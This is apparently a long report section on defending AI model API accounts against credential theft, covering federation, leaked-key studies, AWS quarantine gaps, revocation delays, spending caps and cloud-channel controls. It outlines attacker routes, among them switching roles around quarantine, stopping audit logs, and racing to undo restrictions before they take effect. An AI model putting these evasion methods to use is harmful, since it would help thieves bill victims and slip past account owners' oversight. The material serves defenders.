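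### Tying a key to a place or a machine

Restricting a key to certain network addresses makes a copy on a thief's laptop useless, but it doesn't stop an intruder inside the company's own cloud, as in the D1337-KAIROS case.

A cryptographic proof ties the credential to a machine. The machine holds a private key, which it never sends, and proves its identity by signing something the server can check. OpenAI's guide to workload identity federation describes a version in which a program uses a certificate to obtain a short-lived token, then presents both the token and a certificate with its requests. A thief who had copied only the token would lack the private key. But the guide specifies "an accepted client certificate", which may not have to be the one that obtained the token, so another machine with an accepted certificate might be able to use a stolen token.

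Anthropic has a similar control for iPhone and Mac apps, many of which leak keys. Anthropic's authentication guide describes App Attest, in which an app uses Apple's technology to prove that it is a genuine, unmodified copy. Anthropic then gives that device a token that lasts an hour and can only be used to send messages to the model. The app therefore contains no provider key for a thief to extract.

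### Federation, step by step

Workload identity federation removes the lasting key altogether. It became generally available for Claude on 17 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). It relies on the fact that a cloud company knows which programs run on its machines and can vouch for them. For the insurer's claims program, it would work like this:

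1. An administrator tells Anthropic to trust the identity service of the insurer's cloud provider, and where to find the public keys for checking its signatures.
2. The administrator creates a service account for the claims program and writes a rule. The rule sets which program may act as that account, in which workspace, and how long its tokens last.
3. When the program needs access, the cloud gives it a signed statement of which program it is and where it runs, and the program exchanges this with Anthropic for a short-lived token.
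4. Before each token expires, the program repeats the exchange with a new statement. By default, Anthropic refuses a statement with an ID it has already seen, so a thief can't reuse a copy.

Anthropic's set-up wizard suggests a token lifetime of ten minutes instead of the default hour. A token can last at most twice the time left on the statement, or one minute if that is longer, so a statement with five minutes left gives a token of at most ten minutes.

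If Anthropic's software finds both an API key and the settings for federation, it uses the key. A company that sets up federation but forgets to remove the old key may not notice that it is still using it, because every request succeeds. OpenAI's Codex uses federation when both are present. A federation rule can also be too broad and accept every program in a company's code repositories. And if a program uses a permanent cloud key to get its signed statements, the company still has a lasting secret to protect, because a thief with that key can get statements too.

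### A 30-day leak and a one-hour token

Suppose a programmer at the insurer pastes an API key into public code, and the company revokes it 30 days later. A thief using the key at the highest standard limits for Claude Fable, which allow $64 of use a minute, would reach the account's $200,000 monthly cap in a little over two days. If a new month began before the company revoked the key, the thief could start on another $200,000.

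If the programmer pastes a new one-hour token instead, the thief can spend at most $3,840, and only by starting immediately and using the full limit for the whole hour. A ten-minute token would reduce that to $640. Either token would be useless by the next day. In the Stony Brook experiment, a thief emptied an OpenAI account about a month after the researchers had published the last keys, and a token would have expired long before then.

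Short-lived credentials help much less against the thief who tried Amazon Bedrock ten seconds after taking a credential, or against an intruder who controls the insurer's server and can keep requesting new tokens.

### Scanners that alert the issuer

Secret scanning can catch a key after it leaks. GitHub searches public code for known key formats and reports matches to the issuer. It has done this for OpenAI keys since 2021. GitHub (2021) said the whole process, from finding a key to disabling it, took a few seconds. Anthropic joined in August 2024 and revokes the keys it receives, according to GitHub (2024). GitHub was still adding issuers in 2026, including the email service Resend (GitHub, *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring*, 2026).

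A few seconds may be fast enough to beat most bots. But the arrangement covers only keys that appear in public code on GitHub, come from issuers that have joined, and have a recognisable format. It wouldn't have found the keys in Docker images or those that build tools put into web pages.

Reporting a leaked key to its issuer works much better than reporting it to its owner. When Demir and colleagues emailed owners, 58% of the messages bounced, and the emails reached only 71% of the sites. Of 1,175 working keys, 660 still worked after nearly six months. Meanwhile, the number of exposures on web pages rose again, from 706 to 1,019, probably because owners had accidentally republished keys they had removed. Most of the owners who acknowledged the warning hadn't known about the leak, but one had known and disguised the key so that scanners wouldn't find it.

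### 768 keys to company accounts

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) is the largest test of what happens to leaked cloud keys. Between August 2022 and August 2026, the company's scanners found 64,024 different working AWS keys in old versions of code, AI training datasets, Docker images, software packages and build logs. On 10 August 2026, the researchers retested the 10,616 keys for which they had complete credentials, and 88% still worked.

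One in six of the 64,024 keys was a root key, which belongs to the AWS account itself rather than to a user within it. Nobody can restrict a root key's permissions, and its holder can close the account.

The researchers then queried AWS to find out what each working key could do and who owned it. They linked 817 keys to companies. Of these, 526 were root keys and 242 belonged to users with full administrator permissions, for a total of 768, the number in the title. Anyone who found one of those 768 keys could, among many other things, enable AI models at the company's expense.

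These 768 keys are 94% of the 817 company keys, but that share is misleading. The researchers identified many of the owners by reading the account's contact details, which a key with few permissions doesn't allow. Company keys with few permissions are therefore more likely to be missing from the count.

AWS revealed the creation dates of 2,903 keys. Half were more than five years old, and the oldest was 17. In 86% of cases, the user had no newer key, so the owner had apparently never rotated (replaced) the leaked one. A programmer can publish a five-year-old key today, so Truffle Security's conclusion that almost none of the keys leaked recently doesn't follow from its finding that fewer than 1% were less than a month old.

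Most of the accounts seem to be abandoned experiments. Among those whose bills the researchers could read, the median charge for July was three cents, although nine accounts were charged more than $10,000. Truffle Security thinks the low bills explain why nobody replaces the keys. A stolen key to a low-bill account can still be expensive, because the intruders in Google's investigation ran up large bills with model services their victims had never used.

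Truffle Security published the study to launch a product that analyses leaked AWS keys, but it explained how it selected the keys and began notifying every owner it could identify.

### What Amazon's quarantine leaves possible

Some of these keys gave less access than they appeared to. When AWS finds a user's key in public, it attaches a quarantine policy, which lists actions the user may no longer take, and alerts the customer by email and through a support case. AWS says it doesn't disable the key because doing so could disrupt systems the customer depends on.

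Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to users, 929 were in quarantine. A ban in AWS overrides a permission, so a quarantined administrator doesn't have full control. Truffle Security doesn't state how many of the 242 administrators were in quarantine, so "full control" is a safer claim for the 526 root keys than for the administrators. Quarantine can't contain root keys, because it works by restricting a user.

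The current policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks the most obvious ways to make money from a stolen key. The user can't start servers, create more keys, read stored files or send requests to models on Bedrock. AWS added the Bedrock restrictions in October 2024, a few months after the first reports of LLMjacking, according to Sysdig's *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (2024).

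Truffle Security found 112 users who still had the original quarantine policy, which AWS wrote in August 2020, before Bedrock existed, and has never edited. If those users have permission to call models and no newer restriction, a thief with their credentials could presumably still call them. AWS stopped applying that version in 2023, so the owners have ignored or missed AWS's warnings for about three years.

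Even the current version leaves many actions unblocked. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports criticism from Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS for The Register, that a quarantined user may still be able to switch to other roles, run commands on servers that are already running and stop the audit logs. AWS's list of banned actions includes none of these, though the user must already have had permission for them. Switching roles matters most for model access because each role has its own permissions, so a thief who can switch to one that is allowed to use Bedrock could get around the ban.

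Unlike AWS, Google automatically disables service account keys that leak (Liu and Martucci, 2024, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*). For a key that only gives access to a model, immediate revocation seems clearly right, because the owner can create another in minutes. AWS has a harder decision, since a hospital's database might depend on the same key. But the case for leaving a leaked key active gets weaker the longer its owner ignores the warnings, and it is hard to see why AWS should still accept a key after three years of quarantine.

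### How long a deleted key keeps working

Revocation isn't always immediate, because a large cloud company checks credentials on many servers and a deletion takes time to reach them all. Leon measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, he created a Google API key, deleted it, and kept sending several requests a second until they all failed. Eduard Agavriloae had earlier found a shorter delay on AWS.

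| Credential | Delay after deletion or restriction |
|---|---|
| Google API key, older type | median about 16 minutes, longest nearly 23 |
| Gemini API key, newer type | about 1 minute |
| Google service account key | about 5 seconds |
| AWS user credentials | about 4 seconds |

Access through the older Google keys declined unevenly after deletion. After one minute, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. The maximum delay could be longer than 23 minutes, because ten trials might not include the worst case. During the delay, Google's console shows the owner a message that the deleted key no longer works. It also groups requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label, which makes it hard to see whether a thief is still active. Google declined to fix the delay. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch the traffic until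 then.

In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae showed that four seconds can be long enough for a program run by an intruder with administrator permissions to notice a new restriction and remove it before it takes effect. AWS has since stopped deleted keys from creating new ones, but other forms of the problem remained when he wrote. He recommends first blocking the user with an organisation-wide rule that the intruder can't change, then deleting the keys.

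These delays matter when the owner reacts quickly, and they limit the benefit of faster detection. They make little difference for a key that has been public for months.

### Why people ignore old advice

None of these measures is new, and most cost little or nothing to buy. One could argue that they need no further study and that customers only have to follow the manuals.

Customers have had years to do so, but their reasons for not doing it are fairly understandable. Some find the tools confusing. *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) analysed 779 questions from programmers and found that the most common was how to store secrets when deploying a program. Others are afraid of breaking something. Demir and colleagues found that the most popular websites revoked exposed keys less often than moderately popular ones, perhaps because they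 used the same key in many places. Owners of abandoned accounts have no reason to think about it until they are billed.

Different defaults could change this more than further advice would. In *Secrets and Shadows*, Demirkapi argues that most providers rely on warnings that few customers read, when they should enforce secure settings. Issuers have a motive to keep the current defaults, since a key that works everywhere and never expires makes it easy for new customers to get started.

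An issuer can change a default even after years of careless use, as Google did when it stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini and made new keys restricted by default. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong* (2026), a developer wrote on Google's forum that the console didn't show which keys were unrestricted, and feared that an app would go down within a week. This complaint was more about Google's handling of old keys than about the new default. Customers can still loosen the default, and Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* warns them against adding extra services to a key just in case.

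Narrow scope is easier to defend as a default than expiry. If a new key lacks a permission, the program fails the first time the programmer runs it, and the programmer can fix it immediately. An expired key fails months later, perhaps at night and after the programmer has left. Google Cloud cited developers' reliance on long-lived keys as an obstacle to making service account keys expire by default.

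Anthropic's approach is a reasonable compromise. A customer who creates a key in its console has to choose a lifetime, and can choose "Never" unless the organisation has set a maximum. Anthropic emails the key's creator before a longer-lived key expires. It also lets owners disable and re-enable a key, so they can check whether it is still in use without destroying it. Issuers could go further by making 90 days the default and requiring an administrator to approve "Never". Programs that must run for years without attention would then have a good reason to move to federation, which renews their access automatically.

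## What rate limits and spending caps can and cannot prevent

A thief with a stolen key can use a model as much as the account's limits allow until the key expires or someone revokes it. A rate limit restricts how fast they can use the model, and a spending cap restricts how much they can spend over a set period, usually a month.

### How a token bucket works

Many rate limits, including Anthropic's, use an algorithm called the token bucket. These tokens are units of allowance, not credentials or pieces of text. A bucket might hold ten tokens and gain one every second until it is full. Each request uses one, and the server refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

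Suppose a rate limiter uses a bucket that holds ten request tokens and refills at one a second. If a program sends 15 requests at once after a quiet spell, ten go through and the server refuses five. Three seconds later, three more can go through. The program can make at most 70 successful requests in its first minute, ten from the full bucket and 60 from the refill, and 60 a minute after that. A thief who sends one request a second is never refused and can continue all month.

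The size of the bucket determines how large a burst can be. Morph, a software vendor, describes Claude's buckets as holding a full minute's allowance, but Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second, which leaves almost no room for a burst. In a theft that lasts hours, the refill rate matters much more than the bucket's size.

The Claude API limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, so a thief who sends a few very long prompts will reach the input-token limit long before the request limit.

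### Keys, projects, organisations and regions

A limit can apply to one key, a project (Anthropic's equivalent is the workspace), the whole organisation or a region. The scope determines whether a thief can get a bigger allowance by creating more keys.

Google applies the Gemini API's rate limits to each project, so all keys in a project share one allowance. Anthropic sets its limits for the whole organisation and lets customers set lower ones for most workspaces. OpenAI has limits for organisations and projects, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also mentions a monthly spending limit for a single key. A per-key limit is the most precise of these controls against a leak, because it can stop the stolen key and leave the others working.

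If a cloud platform counts usage separately in each region, a thief with a key that works in four regions gets four allowances. Anthropic's own service has a single allowance for all locations.

### Caps and late alerts

A spending alert only sends a message, while a spending cap stops the service. The two are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, OpenAI refuses requests over a customer's monthly limit only if the customer has also switched on enforcement.

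Alerts can also arrive late. AWS typically updates the figures in its budgeting service every 8 to 12 hours. A thief spending $100,000 a day would run up between $33,000 and $50,000 between updates, and charges also take time to reach the billing data. Customers can link a budget to an automatic action, such as blocking new resources, but the action depends on the same late figures. Private DevOps, a consultancy, prefers alerts based on forecast spending, because an alert at the limit comes after the money is spent. Forecasts help when spending grows steadily, but they do little against a theft that starts and finishes between two updates.

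Caps are faster but not immediate. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. Gemini's project caps, introduced in March, have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything used in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Google's *Billing* says that long-running jobs and agent sessions may also continue past the cap. PPC Land mentions a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes even after he had deleted all his keys. Late billing data could explain this, as could the delay of up to 23 minutes that Leon measured before older Google keys stopped working.

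Some of these caps are new. Baker (2026) reports in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* that OpenAI removed hard caps from its API earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Google Cloud also introduced caps for its wider range of services. According to IT Brief UK, each cap in the public preview covered one service in one project. An intruder can get around such caps by switching on a model service that the victim has never used, since few companies would have set a cap for it.

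### The most a thief can spend

The maximum loss from one stolen key depends on the money left under the cap and on how long the thief has:

L = min(B, T × (r_in × p_in + r_out × p_out))

- L is the largest possible loss.
- B is the amount left to spend under the cap.
- T is the time in minutes until someone revokes the key.
- r_in and r_out are the input and output tokens allowed per minute.
- p_in and p_out are the prices per token.

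The part in brackets is the cost of one minute at full speed. Multiplying it by T gives the cost of the whole theft if nothing interrupts it. The cap stops the theft once the thief has spent B, so the maximum loss is the smaller of that cost and B.

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Start, allows 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute. At $8 and $40 per million, these cost $4 each, or $8 a minute in total. The table applies the formula to all three standard tiers, assuming that the account has spent nothing yet that month:

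| Tier | Cost of one minute | Monthly cap | Loss if revoked after 30 minutes | Loss if revoked after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $8 | $500 | $240 | $500 |
| Build | $24 | $1,000 | $720 | $1,000 |
| Scale | $64 | $200,000 | $1,920 | $92,160 |

A thief would reach the cap in about an hour on Start and 42 minutes on Build, so an owner who takes a day to respond loses no more than one who takes two hours. On Scale, a thief would take more than two days to reach the cap, and until then the loss depends on how quickly someone revokes the key.

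OpenAI sets a similar monthly limit of $200,000 for customers who have bought at least $500 of credit in total. Its top standard tier allows 40 million tokens a minute for its Astra models. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, so a thief could spend $400 a minute on input alone and reach the monthly limit in a little over eight hours.

OpenAI also limits how fast traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer who reaches 1 million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A thief who started at that level on a quiet account could then spend about $375 on input in the first half hour, compared with $12,000 at the maximum rate. If the owner notices the theft quickly, this restriction matters far more than the maximum rate. It helps less on an account whose traffic is already high.

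Google may also limit spending directly, depending on the account's billing history. On its highest tier, the limit is $200 in any ten minutes, or $28,800 a day, whichever models the thief uses. This limit also means a thief can spend much less during the ten-minute delay in enforcing Gemini's project caps.

### Why the real maximum can be higher

The formula gives a maximum only if it includes everything the thief can buy. Anthropic has separate limits for different models, so a thief can use several models at once. At the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, one minute at the full Scale limits costs $80 for Fable 5.1, $80 for Opus 5.5 and $40 for Sonnet 5.5. Adding the $64 for Fable 5.2 brings the total to $264 a minute, and the thief would reach the $200,000 cap in under 13 hours instead of two days.

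Prompt caching is another gap, because cached tokens don't count towards Anthropic's input limit. The customer still pays for them, at $0.20 per million according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In theory, a thief could send 13,000 requests a minute, the Scale limit, each reusing a 200,000-token document. That would add $520 a minute to the bill. Few thieves would want to do this, but someone trying to hurt the victim might.

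The cap can also rise during a theft. Google automatically moves an account to a higher tier, which has a higher cap, once the account has paid enough and enough time has passed since its first payment. Customers who pay in advance can set their balance to refill automatically. On an old account with this setting, a thief's spending could trigger payments that raise the monthly cap from $250 to $2,000 and later to $20,000 or more. Setting Google's optional monthly limit on automatic refills would prevent most of this.

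Customers on Anthropic's Custom tier have no standard monthly cap. Unless they set their own, B is effectively unlimited, and only the rate limits and the time to revocation restrict the loss.

### A million dollars in eight hours

If the 500,000 calls in the Jet Night case really cost $1 million in eight hours, the thief was making roughly 17 calls a second at $2 each, or $125,000 an hour. At that rate, revoking the key after 30 minutes would have limited the loss to about $62,500.

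The thief was spending more than $2,000 a minute, so an immediate cap of $5,000 would have stopped the theft in under three minutes. With a ten-minute delay like the one on Gemini's project caps, the loss would have been closer to $26,000, still under 3% of the reported bill. An alert eight hours later would not have reduced the bill.

A limit on the number of requests might not have helped, because 17 calls a second is only about 1,000 a minute, well below the limit on even Anthropic's lowest standard tier. The cost came from the size of the requests. The implied cost per minute is about eight times the $264 that the four Claude limits allow together, another sign that the bill built up over a longer period, unless the victim had unusually high limits or several accounts.

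### How Sysdig got $46,000 and $100,000 a day

The best-known early estimates of the cost of LLMjacking use the same arithmetic without a spending cap. For Claude 2 in 2024, Brucato used a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, halfway between the input and output prices. That is $8 a minute in each region, or $46,080 a day across four regions.

Brucato's worst-case figure assumes an even mix of input and output. If the thief had used the whole allowance for output, at $0.024 per 1,000 tokens, the total would have been $69,120.

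Four months later, Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, which it expected to cost two to three times as much. Two to three times the first estimate is $92,000 to $138,000 a day. Both estimates describe what an account's limits would have allowed at the time, so they are more useful for choosing a cap than for judging what victims lost.

### What limits miss

Rate limits and spending caps restrict how much someone can use a model, but some harm takes very few requests. Someone who steals a login to a restricted model and asks it to find a flaw in a hospital's software might spend less than a dollar. No practical limit would stop this without also stopping the account's owner, so the developer has to rely on misuse monitoring.

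A thief who steals slowly can also stay under a limit indefinitely. If the insurer spends $8,000 a month on Claude and sets its cap at $10,000 to allow for busy months, a thief can take up to $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, without stopping the service. A tighter cap would reduce the loss but would be more likely to stop the insurer's own work in a busy month.

Limits on each account do even less against someone with many accounts. If the limits allow a loss of L per account, a campaign with N accounts can cause a loss of N × L. Anthropic described one proxy network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At the Start tier's monthly cap of $500 each, they could have used $10 million worth of Claude a month. The real allowance may have been smaller, since Anthropic starts some new accounts on lower limits.

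Lowering limits for new accounts makes a campaign spread across many accounts more expensive, but it also slows legitimate new users, and the organiser can respond by opening more accounts. The developer therefore has to work out which accounts belong to the same campaign.

### Detecting unusual use

Anomaly detection looks for changes from an account's normal behaviour instead of comparing its spending with a fixed amount. Suppose the insurer spends about $300 on a weekday and $20 on a Sunday. If a thief spends $150 one Sunday, the day's total would still be far below any sensible daily limit, but software that has learned the weekly pattern can flag it. Google Cloud's version looks for abnormal daily costs and lists the three items that contributed most to the increase, according to IT Brief UK.

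The weakness of this method is false alarms. A product launch, a month-end report or a programming mistake can look just like a theft on a graph of spending. Suppose a company monitors 200 projects, and each one triggers a false alarm on 1% of days. Staff will have to investigate about 730 false alarms a year. Even if three real thefts occur that year and the software detects them all, more than 99% of the alarms will be false, and people may stop taking them seriously. Making the software less sensitive reduces the false alarms but lets slow thieves steal more before they are detected. A thief who increases their use gradually may also cause the software to treat the higher spending as normal.

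Detection that relies on billing data can be late too. AWS can revise its figures until it finalises the bill, so an alert may concern a day that looked normal at the time. Broadcom's *Receiving AWS cost anomaly alerts from previous days* gives an example of an alert that arrives four days late.

Request logs are usually better than bills for detecting theft because they show where a request came from and which model it used. In the theft that Wiz reconstructed, the thief's first few days of light use would hardly have changed the bill, but an alert for requests from a new address or region could have caught it. The alert would also go off whenever the company moved a program to a new server, but the staff who moved it could quickly explain why.

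False alarms do more damage when software blocks the user automatically. In *Tier 1 / AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Gemini customer reported that Google was refusing every request although the dashboard showed 31 requests a minute out of an allowed 1,000. The customer concluded that a hidden abuse control was responsible. Google may have had another reason, but an honest user in that position can't easily tell. A sensible compromise is to slow suspicious traffic or have a person check it, and to block automatically only when the evidence is strong or spending is very fast.

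### When a cap causes the outage

Some customers would rather risk a large bill than have their service stop. OpenAI warns that hard spending limits can interrupt a live service. When Google announced compulsory caps for Gemini, a customer named Donald asked on its developer forum why Google couldn't simply charge customers for what they used.

Limits and caps can also be applied incorrectly. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, another developer reported that Google kept applying the old, lower limits after the billing page showed an upgrade, blocking image generation on a story website. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend*, a third reported more than eight days of spending-cap errors, with about $250 spent out of an expected $2,000. These individual complaints don't show how often caps fail, but both developers appear to have been paying customers with ordinary uses.

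An attacker can also cause an outage deliberately. With a stolen key, they can spend everything left under the cap, and Anthropic then pauses the account until the first day of the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. Using up the cap would take about 42 minutes on the Build tier, and a lower cap would run out sooner. If the company has a public chatbot, the attacker may not need a key, because they can send the chatbot long questions until the cap is reached.

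Google pauses every project linked to a billing account when the account reaches its tier's cap. If a customer pays in advance, all the keys in those projects stop working when the balance runs out. A leaked key from a forgotten experiment could therefore shut down a company's main product.

This is a good argument against relying on a single cap for everything, but not against caps in general. Removing the cap doesn't guarantee that the service keeps running, because a thief can still use up the rate limit that the owner's programs share, as Brucato noted in 2024. Smaller caps for each project or key limit the damage better. The insurer could give test projects $50 a month each and its claims program much more, with alerts well before the cap and someone on duty who can raise it. On Anthropic's service, it would have to move the claims program out of the default workspace first, because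 customers can't set a spending limit there.

Most companies would lose much less from a few hours without a model than from a $1 million bill. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency calls might reasonably decide that an outage is worse. It could set the cap for that program far above normal use and rely on tight rate limits, alerts based on request logs, and staff who can replace a key at any hour. It should also have a way to sort the calls without the model, since many things besides a cap can make a hosted model unavailable.

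## How one model is protected on each cloud

The keys, limits and logs that protect Claude customers depend on where they bought access. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the same models, but each has its own rules on which credentials work, which models are off by default and who keeps the prompts.

### Who runs the model

Anthropic runs Claude on some channels, and the cloud company runs it on others. The company running the model handles every prompt, so it usually has the best evidence after a theft.

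AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, while Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic advises customers to use Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data. Google Cloud also has two versions, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the first.

The labels in Microsoft Foundry are more confusing. Customers can choose "Hosted on Azure" or "Hosted on Anthropic", but the labels refer only to whose infrastructure the model runs on. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says Anthropic operates the service either way. The Azure option covers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so prompts to Claude Fable bought through Microsoft go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service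 handles data.

### The controls side by side

The table compares Anthropic's own API with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. The Bedrock entries come mainly from two AWS documents, *Data retention* (as of 23 October 2026) and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (as of 4 November). Google's misuse rules are in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* (as of 23 November). Anthropic's *Covered Models* (24 November) and *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (December) apply to Fable and Mythos on every channel.

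All months are in 2026, and "2026" alone means the guide's month is unknown. "Not stated" means the answer isn't in the guides compared here, though it may be on another page. Google, for example, lists its quotas for Claude separately.

| | Claude API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google managed) | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic (Jun) | AWS (Jun) | Google (Nov) | Anthropic (Nov) |
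| Credentials and longest lifetime | API key, no expiry if the customer chooses; federation token, 24 hours (2026) | AWS access key, no expiry; short-term Bedrock key, 12 hours (2026) | Google Cloud credentials; longest lifetime not stated (Nov) | API key, lifetime not stated; Entra ID token, about 1 hour (Nov) |
| Smallest unit of permission | Workspace (2026) | Single action, such as calling models with an API key (2026) | Permission to send requests; limits by model not stated (Nov) | Custom role for model calls (2026) |
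| Models on by default | Yes, except restricted models, and Fable in zero-retention workspaces (Dec) | Fable 5 and 5.1 off (Oct); others not stated (Oct) | Fable off (Nov); others not stated (Nov) | No, someone must deploy each one (Nov) |
| Default rate limit and where it applies | Fable 5.2, lowest tier: 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute for the whole organisation (Nov) | AWS sets it; figure and scope not stated (Jun) | Google sets it; figure and scope not stated (Nov) | Zero on some subscriptions; other figures not stated (Jun) |
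| Spending cap | Yes, $500 a month on the lowest tier (2026) | Not stated; AWS budgets can trigger delayed actions (2026) | Caps per service in preview; whether they cover Claude not stated (2026) | Not stated; customers can monitor and forecast costs (Nov) |
| Prompts in the customer's own log by default | Not stated (2026) | No (2026) | No (Jul) | Not stated (Nov) |
| Prompts kept for safety checks | Fable: at least 30 days (Nov) | Fable 5 and 5.1: up to 30 days (Nov) | Fable: up to 30 days (Nov) | Fable: at least 30 days (Nov) |
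| Who monitors misuse | Anthropic (Nov) | AWS (Nov) | For Fable, Google and Anthropic (Nov) | Anthropic (Nov) |
| What Anthropic can see | Retained prompts and answers, with few staff allowed to read them (Dec) | No prompts or answers (Nov); customer's identity not stated (Nov) | The guides conflict (Nov, Dec) | Prompts and answers (Nov); customer's contact details and usage (Apr) |
| Who can suspend a customer | Anthropic (Sep) | AWS (Nov); Anthropic's powers not stated (Nov) | Google (Nov); Anthropic's powers not stated (Nov) | Not stated (Nov) |

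The AWS guides don't mention Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to its list of Covered Models on 9 November. Anthropic's rules apply to it on every cloud, so AWS probably treats it the same way as Fable 5.1.

### Lasting keys and how to avoid them

Foundry accepts API keys for most Claude models but not for the restricted Mythos models. To use Mythos, a program needs a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. These tokens typically expire after an hour, while a leaked Foundry key for Fable may work for much longer.

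Customers lose much of this benefit if the program stores a long-lived secret for getting new tokens. In June, Microsoft's sample set-up for Entra ID did this by keeping a client secret in the program's environment variables. Customers don't have to follow the sample, because Microsoft's software can also use other credentials it finds where the program runs.

Customers can also avoid permanent access keys on Bedrock, but AWS doesn't require them to. The older route to Claude, described in Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, accepts both permanent keys and temporary credentials. For the newer route, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* recommends a service role, which Bedrock assumes when the developer sends a request.

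A key for one channel doesn't necessarily work on another, even when Anthropic runs both. AWS states that Claude Platform on AWS accepts only keys created for it in AWS's console. This limits the harm from a leaked key but makes the clean-up easier to get wrong. If the insurer discovers a theft and deletes every key in Anthropic's console, a stolen key created in AWS's console will still work.

### Models that start switched off

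Anthropic sells Fable to all its commercial customers, and most of them don't have to enable it first. Someone who steals an ordinary Anthropic API key can probably use Fable immediately.

On Bedrock, AWS refuses requests for Fable 5 and 5.1 until the customer chooses a setting that lets AWS keep and review prompts. The rule exists for misuse monitoring, but it also hinders thieves. In the theft that Wiz reconstructed, a request for Fable 5.1 failed before one for Opus 5.5 succeeded. The first request may have failed because the customer had not chosen the setting, or because the stolen key lacked permission to use Fable.

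An intruder with administrator permissions can change the setting. A company that doesn't need Fable can prevent this with a rule that covers all its AWS accounts. The setting is separate for each region, so allowing Fable in one doesn't allow it in the others.

Google Cloud requires someone to accept the Advanced AI Safety Addendum once in each project. Accepting it requires a permission that belongs to an administrator role, so an intruder with an ordinary developer's login shouldn't be able to do it.

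In Foundry, someone has to deploy a model before anyone can call it, and deploying the first Claude model also requires accepting the terms of sale. Microsoft's June guide adds that some subscriptions have a default quota of zero for Claude, and that student and free-trial accounts can't use it at all. In March, a Microsoft moderator told cosightdev1 (2026), a customer on its forum, that enterprise customers had priority for Claude quota. An intruder in a small company's Azure account might therefore have to ask Microsoft for quota before running up a bill. Microsoft may have relaxed these limits since.

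### The same servers without a spending cap

Anthropic runs both its own API and Claude Platform on AWS, but only its own API has spending caps. In June, Anthropic told customers using the AWS version to rely on AWS's billing controls instead.

New customers of Claude Platform on AWS get Anthropic's lowest rate limits, formerly called Tier 1. If these match the current Start tier, a thief could use $8 worth of Fable 5.2 a minute. On Anthropic's own API, the $500 monthly cap would stop the thief in about an hour. On Claude Platform on AWS, the thief could spend $11,520 a day until someone noticed. AWS updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours, and the thief could spend $3,840 to $5,760 between updates.

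The AWS version's one advantage is that its customers don't move up to higher rate limits automatically, so a thief can't raise the limits by spending more.

### What an investigator finds

Suppose a thief uses the insurer's Claude access for one night. On Bedrock, an investigator can read the thief's prompts if the insurer had already turned on the invocation log. Otherwise, the investigator has only the call records in the audit log.

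On Claude Platform on AWS, the investigator may not even have those call records. The audit log records changes to workspaces by default, but it records requests to the model only if the customer turns on more detailed logging, for which AWS charges extra. Without that logging, the investigator can still look up each workspace's token use in Anthropic's console. That would confirm that someone used Claude heavily overnight but wouldn't necessarily show where the requests came from.

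Google Cloud's prompt-logging feature may not work with the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. In July, the feature worked for Claude only on regional endpoints, which keep requests in one region. By November, those endpoints served only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Either rule may have changed since.

However, Anthropic's November guide recommends the same feature, and Google Cloud advises customers to use it to track misuse of Claude. Google may have extended the feature since July, or these recommendations may not account for the restriction. A customer can check by sending a test request and looking for it in the log.

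Customers can also log only a sample of their requests to save on storage. With a 10% sample, a single test request has a 90% chance of going unlogged, and a theft of 20 requests has about a 12% chance of being missed entirely.

In Foundry, customers can search request and response logs through an Azure service, but Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether this logging is on by default. Each response includes two IDs, and Anthropic asks customers to provide both when they need help finding a request in its systems and Microsoft's.

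For Fable, the copies that companies keep for safety checks might fill some of these gaps, but the guides don't explain whether a customer can get them after a theft. Companies also don't keep the copies for long, so if the insurer discovers the theft from its monthly bill, the thief's first prompts may already be gone. On Bedrock, AWS stores the copies in the region that processed each request, so if a thief uses several regions, the evidence is spread across them. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of their own logs.

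### Who keeps the prompts

AWS has changed its abuse detection policy twice since April. In the April version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised that only software checked for misuse and that Bedrock stored no prompts or answers. AWS could send model developers anonymised results from its classifiers, the programs that sort requests by type of harm, but not the text itself.

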